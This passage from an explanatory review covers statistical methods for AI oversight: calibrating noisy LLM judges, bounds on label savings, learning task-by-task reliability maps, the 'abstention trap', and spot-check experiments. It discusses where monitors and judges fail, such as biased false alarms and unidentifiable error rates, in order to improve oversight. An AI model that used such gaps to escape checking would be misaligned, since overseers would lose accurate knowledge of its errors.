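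The floor matters much less for comparisons. If the check makes mistakes at the same rates on two AIs, the false-alarm rate cancels out of the difference between their flag rates, and only the uncertainty about *J* remains. With 50 wrong and 50 right calibration outputs, that uncertainty is about 10% of *J*, which adds an error of only about half a point to an estimated difference of 5 points. A check that gives a poor estimate of an AI's absolute error rate may still help an overseer notice that a new version is worse than the old one.

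### Getting more out of the same labels

The floor also depends on the estimation method. If the overseer draws the calibration set at random, the share of wrong outputs in it is already an estimate of the error rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction does not use that estimate, because it takes only the check's detection and false-alarm rates from the calibration set.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare it with *prediction-powered inference*, a method that doesn't need the two rates separately. The overseer takes the flag rate on all the outputs and subtracts the amount by which the check overcounted errors in the calibration set. In a tuned version, the overseer adjusts the share of wrong outputs in the calibration set. If this set has more flags than usual, it probably also has more errors than usual, so the overseer lowers the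 estimate. With the good check, the best adjustment is about 0.45 percentage points for each extra flag per hundred outputs.

Chen and colleagues' variance formulas let us calculate the standard deviations, in percentage points, achievable with 100 randomly chosen labels if the check marks an unlimited number of additional outputs.

| Method | Good check | Weak check |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone, no check | 3.0 | 3.0 |
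| Rogan–Gladen correction | 4.4 | 15.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| Tuned version | 2.5 | 2.9 |

Only the tuned version does better than ignoring the check. Chen and colleagues prove that, for right-or-wrong marks and large samples, no method can achieve lower variance than the tuned version without further assumptions.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction, because the other methods need a calibration set with the same share of wrong outputs as the AI's real work. They simulated an AI with 50% accuracy and varied the accuracy in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. Of the methods they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased. In the running example, if the calibration set had equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, prediction-powered inference would give an estimate of 22% instead of 10%. But the correction requires the check to have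 the same detection and false-alarm rates on the calibration set as on the real work. The tuned version of prediction-powered inference is clearly better when the calibration set is a random sample of the AI's current outputs, but the correction is probably safer when the overseer wants to reuse an old calibration set on a new AI.

Lee and colleagues also give a condition for when the correction beats using the same labels directly on the AI's outputs. Under this condition, a judge that is equally good at recognising right and wrong outputs has to mark about 93% of each correctly if the AI's error rate is 10%, and about 85% if the error rate is 50%. None of the seven LLM judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark for chatbots' answers, even GPT-4.1-mini met it.

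*Noisy but Valid* reaches a similar condition for certifying that an error rate is below a limit. Its test converts the limit into a flag rate, then subtracts a safety margin for noise in the marks and the calibration. Suppose an overseer wants to certify an error rate below 15%, with at most a 5% risk of passing an AI at that limit. If the overseer has 10,000 marks from the good check and knows the check's error rates exactly, the flag rate must be below 19.8%, and an AI with a 10% error rate will almost always pass. If the overseer instead estimated the check's error rates from 50 wrong and 50 right outputs, the cut-off for the flag rate averages 14.4%, and the same AI passes only about one time in four. With 100 perfect checks and no judge, it would pass about one time in three.

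*Noisy but Valid* calls the loss from having to estimate the judge's error rates the "Oracle Gap". In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, the noisy test did considerably better than direct labelling when the judge was good, but no practical method matched a test with known judge error rates.

### Why a judge saves at most half the labels

A better method of estimation can't remove the limit altogether. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can have a lower variance than the tuned version of prediction-powered inference, if all it has to work with is right-or-wrong marks. The value of a judge then depends on the correlation ρ between its marks and the true ones (a different quantity from Moscarini and Smith's ρ). With unlimited marks from the judge, each label is worth at most

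1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. For the good check, ρ is 0.56, so 100 labels do the work of at most 145. For the weak check, ρ is 0.19, and 100 labels do the work of 104.

Their main theorem shows that ρ² is at most 0.5 when a judge's marks are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the AI's outputs are. Such a judge can save at most half of the labels. The good check meets both conditions, since it marks 89% of outputs correctly and the AI gets 90% right.

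The theorem follows from counting mistakes. The AI's errors consist of those the judge catches and those it misses. The judge's mistakes consist of the errors it misses and its false alarms. If the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the AI, its false alarms must be at least as numerous as the errors it catches, so at least half of the outputs it flags are in fact right. Write *p* for the share of flagged outputs that are wrong, which is then at most one half. For a judge with positive *J*, the squared correlation can be written as

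ρ² = [(*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)] × [(*d* − *r*) / (1 − *r*)]

The first factor can't exceed one half if *p* doesn't, and the second can't exceed 1.

A judge that flags outputs at random does not reduce the number of labels needed, even if most of its marks are correct and its flag rate equals the true error rate.

Dorner and colleagues computed the largest possible savings factor on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, where experts pick the better of two chatbot answers. With right-or-wrong marks, the factor stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MMLU it was often well below two, even for some judges stronger than the model they marked. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of only its verdict helped somewhat, and the factor then slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B as well.

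The limit doesn't apply where checking is easier than doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the AI could in principle make each label as informative as four would be without the judge. An overseer also doesn't have to repeat the calibration if the judge's error rates carry over from one AI to the next. But this section's opening comparison, where 29 batches of good checks were as informative as 9 batches of perfect ones, holds only if someone has already measured the good check's error rates very precisely. If the overseer has to measure them on a random sample of this AI's outputs, reaching a standard deviation of 1 point takes about 620 perfect checks with the tuned method, compared with 900 without the judge.

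### When nobody has measured the check

Without a calibration set, the overseer learns only the flag rate. A flag rate of 17% could come from the good check with an error rate of 10%, a perfect check with an error rate of 17%, or a check that catches half the errors and raises no false alarms with an error rate of 34%. If the false-alarm rate is 17%, the AI might make no errors. More marks would estimate the flag rate more precisely but couldn't distinguish between these explanations, so statisticians say that the error rate is not *identified*.

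A Bayesian overseer will still get a posterior, but where it settles depends on the prior. Suppose two overseers both believe that the check catches 80% of errors, but one believes that its false-alarm rate is 10% and the other that it is 5%. After a million marks with a flag rate of 17%, the first is certain that the AI errs 10% of the time and the second that it errs 16% of the time. Both expect the check to flag about 17% of the next batch, so no future batch will resolve their disagreement.

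*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in LLM judges that compare pairs of answers and prefer elaborate ones. A common remedy is to fit a statistical model with a quality score for each answer and a bonus for elaborate style. But raising the quality scores of all elaborate answers by some amount and lowering the bonus by the same amount leaves the model's predictions unchanged. In 48 sets of comparisons by real judges, every size of bonus fitted the data exactly equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons did not change this. The "debiased" scores came from the prior, which assumed that style and quality were unrelated.

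That assumption is sometimes good enough. Xu and colleagues built sets of 30 answers in which style was unrelated to quality, and asked the judges to find the best five. For five cheap, biased judges, the correction raised the share of the best answers they found by 20 to 32 percentage points. It made the results worse on two other datasets, where longer answers tended to be better. Trusted labels for about ten answers were enough to test whether the correction helped. Showing the judge the same content in a plain and an elaborate version also solved the problem, because any difference in its verdicts had to come from the style.

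The statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that a Bayesian who gives the truth a positive probability will eventually learn it from informative signals, so two people who see the same signals will end up agreeing. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that this classical result depends on both people knowing how the signals work. Even a very small doubt about that can keep them from ever agreeing.

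In one example, two people watch the same stream of signals to learn whether the world is in state A or state B. One is almost sure that the signals are correct about 80% of the time, and the other is almost sure that they are correct about 82% of the time. Each also allows a tiny probability that the accuracy could be anything, in which case the signals reveal nothing about the state. Suppose the signals eventually point to A 80% of the time. The first person concludes that the state is A. The second decides that 80% is too far from the expected 82%, treats the signals as uninformative and returns to the prior. At the start, each expected to learn the truth and expected the other to fail. If their priors for A were one third and two thirds, their final beliefs differ by at least about a third, however small their initial doubt about the accuracy was.

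Acemoglu and colleagues find that as doubt about signal rates gets smaller, disagreement fades if the probabilities of surprising rates fall off as fast as in a Gaussian, but can persist if they fall off more slowly. They also show that the two people's beliefs can stay close for a long time before they separate. The simpler case of the two overseers probably matters more for overseeing an AI, since doubts about an untested LLM judge are seldom tiny.

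Refusing to doubt the check is no better. Suppose an overseer is certain that the check is the good one and that the AI's error rate is either 5% or 10%, so the flag rate should be 13.5% or 17%. If the flag rate is actually 25%, at least one of these assumptions must be wrong. Bayes' rule still moves the overseer from even odds to about 200 to 1 in favour of 10% after two batches, faster than if the assumptions had been true. The overseer could detect the mistake by comparing the observed flag rate with the two expected ones, but not from the posterior alone.

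### What bounds on the check's errors recover

An overseer who knows only roughly how accurate a check is can still put bounds on the AI's error rate. Suppose the check flags 17% of outputs, its detection rate (the share of errors it flags) is between 70% and 90%, and its false-alarm rate (the share of correct outputs it flags) is between 5% and 15%. The AI's error rate must then lie between 2.7% and 18.5%. In this example, knowing the false-alarm rate exactly helps far more than knowing the detection rate exactly. A false-alarm rate of exactly 10% narrows the range to between 8.8% and 11.7%, while a detection rate of exactly 80% narrows it only to between 3.1% and 16%.

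*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines such bounds with labelled data. Its method finds the error rate, detection rate and false-alarm rate that together best explain the labels and the judge's marks, while keeping the judge's detection and false-alarm rates within set intervals. Intervals that are too wide have no effect, while overly narrow ones bias the result if they exclude the true rates.

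Each interval covers the middle 75% of the posterior for that rate, calculated from the labelled data. If the good check caught 8 of 10 wrong outputs and flagged 9 of 90 right ones, the detection rate would have to lie between about 60% and 88%, and the false-alarm rate between about 7% and 15%. More labels narrow the intervals.

The method lowered the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all outputs alike, about as much as 10% more labels would. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. The gains are modest partly because the intervals come from the same labels as the estimate, so they add no outside knowledge about the judge. Bounds from an independent source could reduce the error further, and *Noisy but Valid* also finds that prior limits on a judge's error rates can narrow the Oracle Gap.

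Shen and colleagues got a larger improvement by no longer assuming that a judge is equally reliable on every output. They grouped the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimated a separate error rate, detection rate and false-alarm rate for each group, which reduced the average squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best competing method.

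## Learning where an AI is reliable, task by task

Giving each group of outputs its own error rate is a first step towards a *reliability map*, which shows the AI's error rate, or the expected size of its errors, for each kind of task. Suppose 80% of the electricity company's questions are about ordinary bills, where the AI errs 5% of the time. The other 20% come from customers with solar panels, who sell power back to the grid, and the AI errs on 30% of those. The overall error rate is still 10%. If the company knows only this average, it has to use the AI for all the questions or for none. With the map, it can use the AI for ordinary bills and have its clerks handle the solar ones.

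Estimating each group's error rate separately takes many checks if there are many groups. An overseer can learn faster if a check on one task is also evidence about similar tasks. Gans models how fast an overseer learns this way, and why they may never learn about some tasks.

### Gaps in what the AI knows

Gans places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the right answer at randomly scattered points, and between them it interpolates linearly from the nearest known point on each side. The true answers follow a Brownian motion, a random path on which the difference between two tasks' answers has a variance equal to the distance between the tasks. For a task at distances *a* and *b* from the known points on either side, the AI's expected squared error is *ab*/(*a* + *b*). This error is zero at the known points and largest in the middle of a gap, and its average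 over a gap of length *X* is *X*/6.

If two gaps have lengths 2 and 8, a benchmark with equally many questions from each gives an average squared error of 0.83. But if users' tasks are spread evenly along the line, 80% of them fall in the longer gap, and the average squared error for users is 1.13. Statisticians call this the *inspection paradox*. It also explains why passengers who arrive at a bus stop at random wait, on average, longer than half the average interval between buses.

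In general, the error users encounter is 1 + CV² times the error on such a benchmark, where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. If the known points are completely random, CV is 1, so users encounter twice the benchmark error. Adding more known points at random shortens the gaps but doesn't change this ratio.

The benchmark is also a poor guide to what a developer should fix. Its figure would fall to 0.56 whether the developer added a known point in the middle of the longer gap or the shorter one, but users' average error would fall from 1.13 to 0.60 in the first case and only to 1.10 in the second.

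The factor of two depends on users' tasks falling evenly along the line, which they probably don't, since developers tend to have the most data about the most common tasks. A benchmark that gave equal weight to ordinary and solar bills would show an error rate of 17.5%, while the electricity company's actual rate is 10%. More generally, according to *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), an organisation loses more than the benchmark suggests exactly when it uses the AI most for the tasks the AI handles worst. Gans proposes that providers report performance by task category, so that each organisation can apply its own weights.

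A map of where the AI is reliable can be valuable even if the AI is mediocre on average. Suppose using the AI for every task is exactly as good as never using it. By Gans's formulas, a user who could see the map would use the AI for about six tasks in ten and gain about a third of what an error-free AI would provide.

### Noisy readings of the map

An overseer can't see the map and has to learn it from checks. Gans writes *V*(*x*) for the AI's expected squared error on task *x*, and allows it to stand for other measures of unreliability, such as an error rate. Each check gives the overseer a reading

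*y* = *V*(*x*) + noise

where the noise is Gaussian, with mean zero and the same variance σ² for every task.

Gans argues that readings would be noisy because tasks vary even within one prompt template, evaluation is imperfect, and organisations use spot audits, consensus checks or downstream signals in place of the ground truth. None of these reasons implies that the noise is Gaussian. Gans assumes Gaussian noise "for analytical convenience", and because a formula for information that the main theorem needs is exact in that case.

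The assumption's other part, that the noise has mean zero, is more doubtful, because a judge's false alarms bias the readings, and the bias can differ from task to task. Suppose the company's judge catches 80% of errors on every task but has a false-alarm rate of 10% on ordinary bills and only 3% on business bills. If the AI errs on 5% of ordinary bills and 8% of business bills, the judge will flag 13.5% of ordinary bills and 9.2% of business bills. The company would wrongly conclude that the AI is safer on business bills.

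### How one check changes beliefs about other tasks

A *Gaussian process* describes the overseer's beliefs about the whole map from tasks to errors. The overseer has a best guess and a variance for the error on each task, and a *kernel*, *k*(*x*, *x′*), which gives the covariance between the errors on any two tasks. The kernel expresses how similar the overseer thinks the tasks are. It might be high for two phrasings of the same question and zero for a billing question and a legal one. The overseer's beliefs about the errors on any set of tasks form a joint Gaussian distribution.

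Suppose the overseer checks task *x′* and gets the reading *y*. For every other task *x*, the best guess moves by

*k*(*x*, *x′*) / (*k*(*x′*, *x′*) + σ²) × (*y* − previous guess for *x′*)

and the variance falls by

*k*(*x*, *x′*)² / (*k*(*x′*, *x′*) + σ²)

where *k* is the covariance under the overseer's beliefs just before the check. If the covariance is zero, nothing changes. For the checked task itself, the formulas reduce to the ordinary updating of a single error rate.

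Suppose the company initially expects an error rate of 20% on both ordinary and solar bills, with a standard deviation of 10 points for each and a correlation of 0.8 between them. It then checks 100 ordinary bills and gets an estimate of 5%. With the perfect check and a noise variance of 9, its best guess falls to 6.2% for ordinary bills and to 9.0% for solar bills, which it hasn't checked. The standard deviation for solar bills falls from 10 points to 6.4. With the weak check, the guess for solar bills falls only to 16.5% and the standard deviation to 9.0 points. The standard deviation for solar bills can't fall below 6 points however many ordinary bills the company checks, because a correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variance unexplained.

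In fact the AI gets 30% of solar bills wrong, so the company has revised its belief in the wrong direction and become more confident in it. The formulas are correct, but the company overestimated how similar the two kinds of bill are for the AI. Gans treats the Gaussian process as a model of the overseer's beliefs and accepts that those beliefs may be wrong.

*Jaggedness*, the uneven performance that gives Gans's paper its title, makes this mistake likely. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026), one of the few papers so far to cite the model, studies a neural network on an artificial task where the researchers know every intermediate step. The network sees a board of records and has to predict the category of the next board, which depends on a sum over part of the current board and on a "mode" carried over from earlier ones. It learned to compute some of the sums better than others,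 which explained part of the unevenness in its predictions. Two identical boards can also need different predictions because different boards came before them, and an overseer who judged similarity only by the current board would treat these as the same task.

### The speed-limit theorem

To work out how many checks it takes to learn the whole map, Gans measures progress by the worst-case variance *m*, the overseer's variance for the most uncertain task. The theorem assumes that the overseer always checks that task next, a strategy called *uncertainty sampling*.

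It also uses *information gain*, which measures how much a set of checks reduces the overseer's uncertainty. A check with noise variance σ², on a task where the overseer's variance is *v*, gives ½ ln(1 + *v*/σ²) units of information. The company's first batch of ordinary bills gives 1.25 units with the perfect check and 0.17 with the weak one. A second such batch with the perfect check adds only 0.33, because the company already knows most of what it could learn from it. The most information that any choice of *t* checks could give is γ. If tasks are closely related, γ grows slowly with *t*, because later checks mostly repeat what earlier ones showed.

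The theorem says that after *t* checks

*m* ≤ 4σ²γ / (*t* − *t*₀)

where *t*₀ is the number of checks it takes until no task's variance exceeds the noise variance. Variances are in units where the prior variance of any task is at most 1.

The proof starts from the definition of γ, which limits the total information from all the checks to at most γ. After *t*₀, the ratio *v*/σ² is at most 1, and ln(1 + *a*) is at least *a*/2 for any *a* between 0 and 1. Each later check therefore provides at least *v*/(4σ²) units of information, so the values of *v* for these checks add up to at most 4σ²γ. Because the overseer always checks the most uncertain task, each *v* is the worst-case variance at the time of the check. The worst-case variance never rises, so its final value is at most the average of these earlier values, which is at most 4σ²γ/(*t* − *t*₀).

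Some simple cases, where the worst-case variance is easy to calculate exactly, show how tight the bound is. Each uses 100 checks and a prior variance of 1.

| Case | True worst-case variance | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| One task, noise variance 1 | 0.0099 | 0.092 |
| One task, noise variance 0.1 | 0.0010 | 0.014 |
| Ten unrelated tasks, noise variance 1 | 0.091 | 0.48 |

The bound is between 5 and 14 times too high. Most of the excess comes from averaging over the early checks, when the variance was still large. A little of it is easy to remove, since ln(1 + *a*) is at least 0.69*a* in the relevant range, and using this would lower the 4 in the formula to about 2.9.

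The bound falls more slowly than the noise variance σ², because less noisy checks bring more information and so raise γ. In the table, cutting the noise variance tenfold lowers the bound only 6.6-fold, although the true variance falls almost tenfold.

The theorem limits how much uncertainty can remain, so it guarantees a minimum speed of learning. Gans calls it a "speed limit on mastery", but a speed limit would show that no overseer can learn faster. The conclusion that learning can be very slow is still right in some cases. For example, if ten yes-or-no features describe a task, such as whether the customer has solar panels, there are 1,024 combinations. If the overseer regards every combination as unrelated to the others, reducing each one's standard deviation from 10 points to 1 takes about 900 perfect checks, or about 920,000 in total.

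### Smooth maps, rough maps and many dimensions

How fast γ grows depends on how smooth the overseer believes the map to be and on the number of dimensions *d* in which tasks vary. Gans takes the growth rates for two kernel families from earlier research. For the *squared-exponential* kernel, which describes very smooth maps, γ grows no faster than (ln *t*) to the power of *d* + 1, up to a constant. For *Matérn* kernels, which describe rougher maps, γ grows no faster than about *t* to the power of *d*/(2ν + *d*), where a higher ν means a smoother map.

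With the Matérn rate, the theorem's bound falls in proportion to *t* to the power of −2ν/(2ν + *d*), ignoring logarithmic factors. The table shows the factor by which the overseer must multiply the number of checks to halve the bound.

| Dimensions | ν = 0.5 (rough) | ν = 1.5 | ν = 2.5 (smoother) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 20 | 8 |

With ν = 1.5, reducing the bound tenfold takes about 22 times as many checks in one dimension and more than 21,000 times as many in ten.

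These rates describe the long run. For the squared-exponential kernel in ten dimensions, the growth rate divided by *t* keeps rising until *t* reaches about 60,000, so with fewer checks the rate doesn't guarantee any progress.

Gans suggests that the difference in dimensions explains why people quickly learn to use an AI for structured work with stable templates but struggle to do so for open-ended tasks. This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it on data, and nobody knows how many dimensions a real AI's reliability map has or how smooth it is. An overseer can reduce the number of dimensions by narrowing the work, for example by accepting only bills in one format.

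The Gaussian model also fits error rates imperfectly. Its prior has mean zero, so before any checks the overseer gives every task a 50% chance of having a negative error rate, even though error rates can't be negative. The overseer could model the logarithm of the error rate instead, but the readings would then no longer equal the logarithm plus Gaussian noise, so the exact formulas would no longer apply. Real noise also varies with *V*, as shown earlier for pass-or-fail checks.

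A less obvious problem is that the formula for the variance doesn't include the readings. An overseer who found ten serious errors in a row on a supposedly safe task would revise the estimates for that task and its neighbours, but would become more certain about all of them. Most people would suspect that their assumptions about how the tasks relate were wrong. To represent that doubt, the overseer would have to treat the kernel itself as uncertain.

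### The abstention trap

In uncertainty sampling, the overseer chooses the tasks where it knows least about the AI, which may be unacceptable in high-stakes work. Gans therefore also considers a cautious overseer, who relies on the AI for a task only if the estimated error plus some multiple of its standard deviation is below a limit.

Suppose the electricity company uses the AI for a type of bill only if the estimated error rate plus two standard deviations is at most 18%. It has checked a very large number of ordinary bills and knows that the AI gets 5% of them wrong. For solar bills, its estimate is 8% with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, which gives 20%, so the clerks keep those bills. The developer then releases a new version that gets only 3% of solar bills wrong and is unchanged on ordinary ones. If the company checks only the answers it uses, which are all for ordinary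 bills, its results will look the same as before and it will never discover the improvement.

Gans calls this the *abstention trap* and proves a result about two possible new versions of an AI. They perform identically on and near the tasks the overseer has already checked, but one is better on tasks further away. Identical results lead to identical beliefs, so an overseer who gets feedback only on tasks given to the AI will believe and choose the same things with either version until it first gives the AI a task outside the familiar area. If the overseer never does this, it gains nothing from the improvement.

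The paper also assumes that beliefs about tasks more than a certain distance apart are unrelated. The proof works without this assumption, but the assumption makes the trap harder to escape, because checks on familiar tasks can't raise the overseer's confidence in distant ones. The paper further assumes that a new version is never worse than the old one on any task, which rules out the possibility that the overseer is right to be cautious. Without this assumption, staying with familiar tasks after an update might be sensible, although even those would need checking again.

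The trap also occurs only if the overseer is pessimistic about untested tasks. Under the model's prior, the best guess for an untested task is an error of zero, so only the margin for uncertainty stops the overseer from handing it over. With a small enough margin, the overseer would hand over untested tasks immediately and soon learn how well the AI does them.

In practice, the easiest assumption to relax is that the overseer gets feedback only from tasks it gives to the AI. The company's clerks already work out the solar bills, so the company has the correct answers. It can run the AI on the same questions, without sending the AI's answers to anyone, and compare the results. The trap is more serious if nobody does the task without the AI, or if the only way to find out whether an answer was right is to act on it. Gans recommends interfaces that make verification easier or encourage people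 to try tasks just beyond those they already trust the AI to do.

An overseer can also escape the trap when the AI improves on familiar tasks. Suppose the new version gets only 2% of ordinary bills wrong. If the company starts again from the same prior and checks many ordinary bills, its estimate of the error rate on solar bills will fall to 5.6%. Adding two standard deviations gives 17.6%, so the company will start giving solar bills to the AI. Gans calls such effects "frontier spillovers" and counts them as a benefit. But the company would make the same decision if the AI still got 30% of solar bills wrong, and would discover the errors only in answers it had already used.

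*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) also models delegation with a similar gap in feedback. A person adjusts how much work to hand over using actual results from the delegated tasks and a belief about the AI's average loss on the rest. The AI's skill varies randomly from task to task, so there is no pattern to learn, but the unevenness still raises the average loss. If *s* is the AI's skill on a task, with 1 being perfect, the loss is (1 − *s*)². An AI with a skill of 1 on half the tasks and 0.6 on the other half has an average loss of 0.08, twice that of an AI with a skill of 0.8 on every task.

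In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI that made errors on either easy or hard diagram-drawing tasks. People used the AI less after seeing more errors, but errors on easy tasks didn't reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The experiment didn't test whether people can learn where an AI makes errors, which the researchers suggest for future work.

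### A system that learns such a map

*BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) describes a system that learns from verified results where AI models are reliable. A central language model answers questions with advice from six other models. The system estimates how likely the central model and each adviser are to be right on the current question. It then gives more weight to advisers with higher estimates, or ignores them all if it estimates that the central model would do better alone.

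BaRe-Mem judges which questions are similar by using the central model's internal representations of the question and of each answer. It predicts reliability as a weighted sum of the features in these representations and updates the weights after each verified result. This is equivalent to a Gaussian process with a simple kernel, and the update has the same form as the one in Gans's model.

The system scores a correct answer as +1 and a wrong one as −1, and assumes that the scores have Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. The variance is 1 only for a source that is right half the time. For one that is right 90% of the time, it is 0.36. The mistaken assumption pulls the estimates towards 50%. For an adviser that is always wrong, the predicted score approaches −1, which the system converts into a 16% chance of being right. In tests where almost all of the advisers' answers were wrong, the estimates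 stayed at around 20%. The distortion does limited harm because the system mostly needs to know which source is better, and the order of the sources tends to be preserved.

To test the system, Feng and colleagues replaced a share of the advisers' answers with fluent but wrong ones. The table shows the accuracy of one central model, Qwen3-14B, on six benchmarks where the advisers' abilities vary a lot between tasks.

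| Share of advice replaced | No advice | Advice without BaRe-Mem | With BaRe-Mem | Questions on which BaRe-Mem took advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.5% | 69.8% | 76.1% | 90% |
| 50% | 66.5% | 60.4% | 71.6% | 76% |
| 100% | 66.5% | 50.6% | 68.6% | 21% |

Much of the protection came from being able to ignore all the advisers when necessary. A version that weighted the advisers by reliability but always took advice scored 75.6% when none of the advice was replaced and 54.7% when all of it was.

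Verifying about 170 questions, fewer than 1% of the total, already gave a clear improvement over no feedback. The model's internal representation has many dimensions, so the growth rates for rough maps would suggest that far more checks were needed. So few may have been enough because the system gains a lot just from learning which advisers are good overall, which takes little data.

A second experiment supports this explanation. A lead model assigned a group of worker models 6,404 sub-tasks from MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. If a check against the dataset's answers rejected a worker's report, the next worker in the ranking tried. Across six lead models, BaRe-Mem completed between 51.9% and 55.0% of the full tasks, which was 9.1 to 11.4 percentage points more than when the lead model chose workers by itself. Much of that gain came from ranking workers by their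 past number of successes. Accounting for which worker is good at which kind of question added another 1.8 to 4.9 points.

These experiments don't show how well the system would learn from imperfect checks, because the feedback came from the datasets' own answers and the noise was only an assumption in the system's formulas. Feedback from an LLM judge that favoured one adviser's style would have given the system wrong estimates of where each adviser is reliable. The order of the feedback also doesn't affect the estimates, so a result from before an adviser was updated counts as much as one from after.

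The routing experiment also had the kind of feedback that leads to the abstention trap, because the system updated a worker's estimated reliability only when the lead model used that worker. Every estimate started at 50%, so a worker that was right 60% of the time could stay ahead of an untried one that would be right 90% of the time. The system would discover the better worker only after a check rejected the first one's report.

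## Experiments on questions with known answers: human spot checks and automated judges

Researchers can also use the answer keys that supplied BaRe-Mem's feedback to test how well checking works. They have an AI answer questions from a dataset, then use the key to calculate its true error rate. Next, they hide the key and reveal only the entries for a small sample, as if a person had checked those answers. The difference between the estimate from the sample and the true rate is the estimation error, which an overseer who runs a single audit without a key can't calculate. Because no one has to check the answers by hand, researchers can repeat the audit thousands of times with different samples and see how large the error typically is.

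In October 2026, Choi and colleagues compared two ways of using human labels (answers that a trusted person has marked): checking the AI directly and calibrating an LLM judge. They used 8,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a text-only exam in many subjects, and 1,000 from MMMU-Pro.

### Spot checks grouped by confidence

The AI gave each answer a number from 1 to 100 for how likely it was to be right. Choi and colleagues sorted the answers into groups by this confidence, drew answers at random within each group, and weighted the groups by size. GPT-5.5 answered 80.54% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. The researchers simulated 5,000 audits of this model for each of five label budgets and each way of dividing the labels among the groups. The typical errors with 200 labels were as follows.

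| How the 200 labels were divided | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Equally among the groups | 4.56 |
| In proportion to group size | 2.46 |
| In the best possible way, using the hidden answers | 2.41 |

All three methods were almost free of bias, but the equal split was less accurate than ignoring confidence and choosing 200 answers at random from the whole set, which would give a typical error of about 2.8 points. The 200 labels were about as informative as 73 randomly chosen ones under the equal split, and as about 250 under the proportional split.

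The equal split does badly because most answers fall into one or two groups. Suppose an AI is highly confident in 90% of its answers and gets 15% of those wrong. With four groups, an equal split gives this one 50 labels, and its estimated error rate then adds 4.5 points of noise to the overall estimate. With 180 labels, it would add only 2.4 points. The equal split measures the small groups' error rates precisely, but those rates hardly affect the overall estimate.

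Neyman allocation, the best possible division, gives each group labels in proportion to its size times √(*e*(1 − *e*)), where *e* is the group's error rate. It barely improves on the proportional split because this square root changes slowly, from 0.3 at an error rate of 10% to 0.5 at 50%. An overseer who doesn't know the groups' error rates can approximate it by first checking ten answers from each group. Pooling those ten with the later checks would bias the estimate. If the first ten happen to contain few errors, the group gets few further checks, so the first ten keep a large weight in its estimate. Choi and colleagues avoid this by using the first ten only to count the errors among those ten answers and using the later sample to estimate the rest of the group.

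For this to work, the AI's confidence has to separate answers with different error rates, but it doesn't have to be accurate. On MMMU-Pro, all eight models were overconfident on average, Claude Sonnet 5 by 10 points and the worst model by 60. If confidence fails to separate the answers, a proportional split still gives an estimate almost as precise as plain random sampling would.

The random choice within groups is essential. If the overseer had picked the 200 answers another way and could assume nothing about the other 7,800, GPT-5.5's accuracy could be anywhere from 2% to 99.5%. With random choice, Choi and colleagues give a guarantee that holds whatever the groups' error rates are, but it is very loose. For 200 labels allocated in proportion to group size, the chance that the estimate is off by 5 points or more is guaranteed only to be at most 74%. Under a Gaussian with a standard deviation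 of 2.46 points, that chance is about 4%.

### When a judge saves human labels

In the second method, eight models each marked the answers of the other seven, giving 56 pairs of judge and judged model on each benchmark. The judge saw the question, the options and the chosen answer, but not the answer key. After dropping a few unreadable replies, Choi and colleagues had 413,562 judgments on MMLU-Pro and 55,971 on MMMU-Pro.

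They then asked how many human labels each method needs for the same precision. Their *label-efficiency ratio* is the number needed for direct checking divided by the number needed to calibrate the judge. In terms of the AI's error rate *e* and the judge's detection rate *d*, false-alarm rate *f* and discrimination *J*, it is

*e*(1 − *e*)*J*² / [*e*√(*d*(1 − *d*)) + (1 − *e*)√(*f*(1 − *f*))]²

A ratio above 1 means the judge saves labels. For the AI with an error rate of 10%, the ratio is 0.46 with the good check and 0.04 with the weak one, so calibrating the good check takes more than twice as many labels as checking the AI directly.

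Only 6 of the 56 pairs had a ratio above 1 on MMLU-Pro, and none did on MMMU-Pro. The highest ratio was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. A ratio of 1.45 saves at most 31% of the labels.

Many of the judges looked accurate. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's MMLU-Pro answers correctly, but its ratio was 0.25, so a label used to calibrate it was a quarter as useful as a label used to check GPT-5.5 directly. GPT-5.5 is right about 80.5% of the time, so accepting every answer would be almost as accurate. A judge that rejected 39% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones would have an accuracy of 84% and a ratio of 0.25. GPT-5.5's accuracy as a judge of Llama was only slightly higher, at 89%, but Llama makes many more errors. If an AI errs 60% of the time, a judge that marks 89% of both right and wrong answers correctly has a ratio of about 1.5.

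The ratio also makes the judges look more useful than they are, because it assumes that they can mark an unlimited number of answers and that the overseer has the ideal mix of right and wrong answers for calibration. For the judge in the example above, 35% of the calibration answers should be wrong, but only 19.5% of GPT-5.5's answers are. To find 35 wrong answers, someone would have to check about 180 at random, and those checks would already give a good direct estimate of the error rate.

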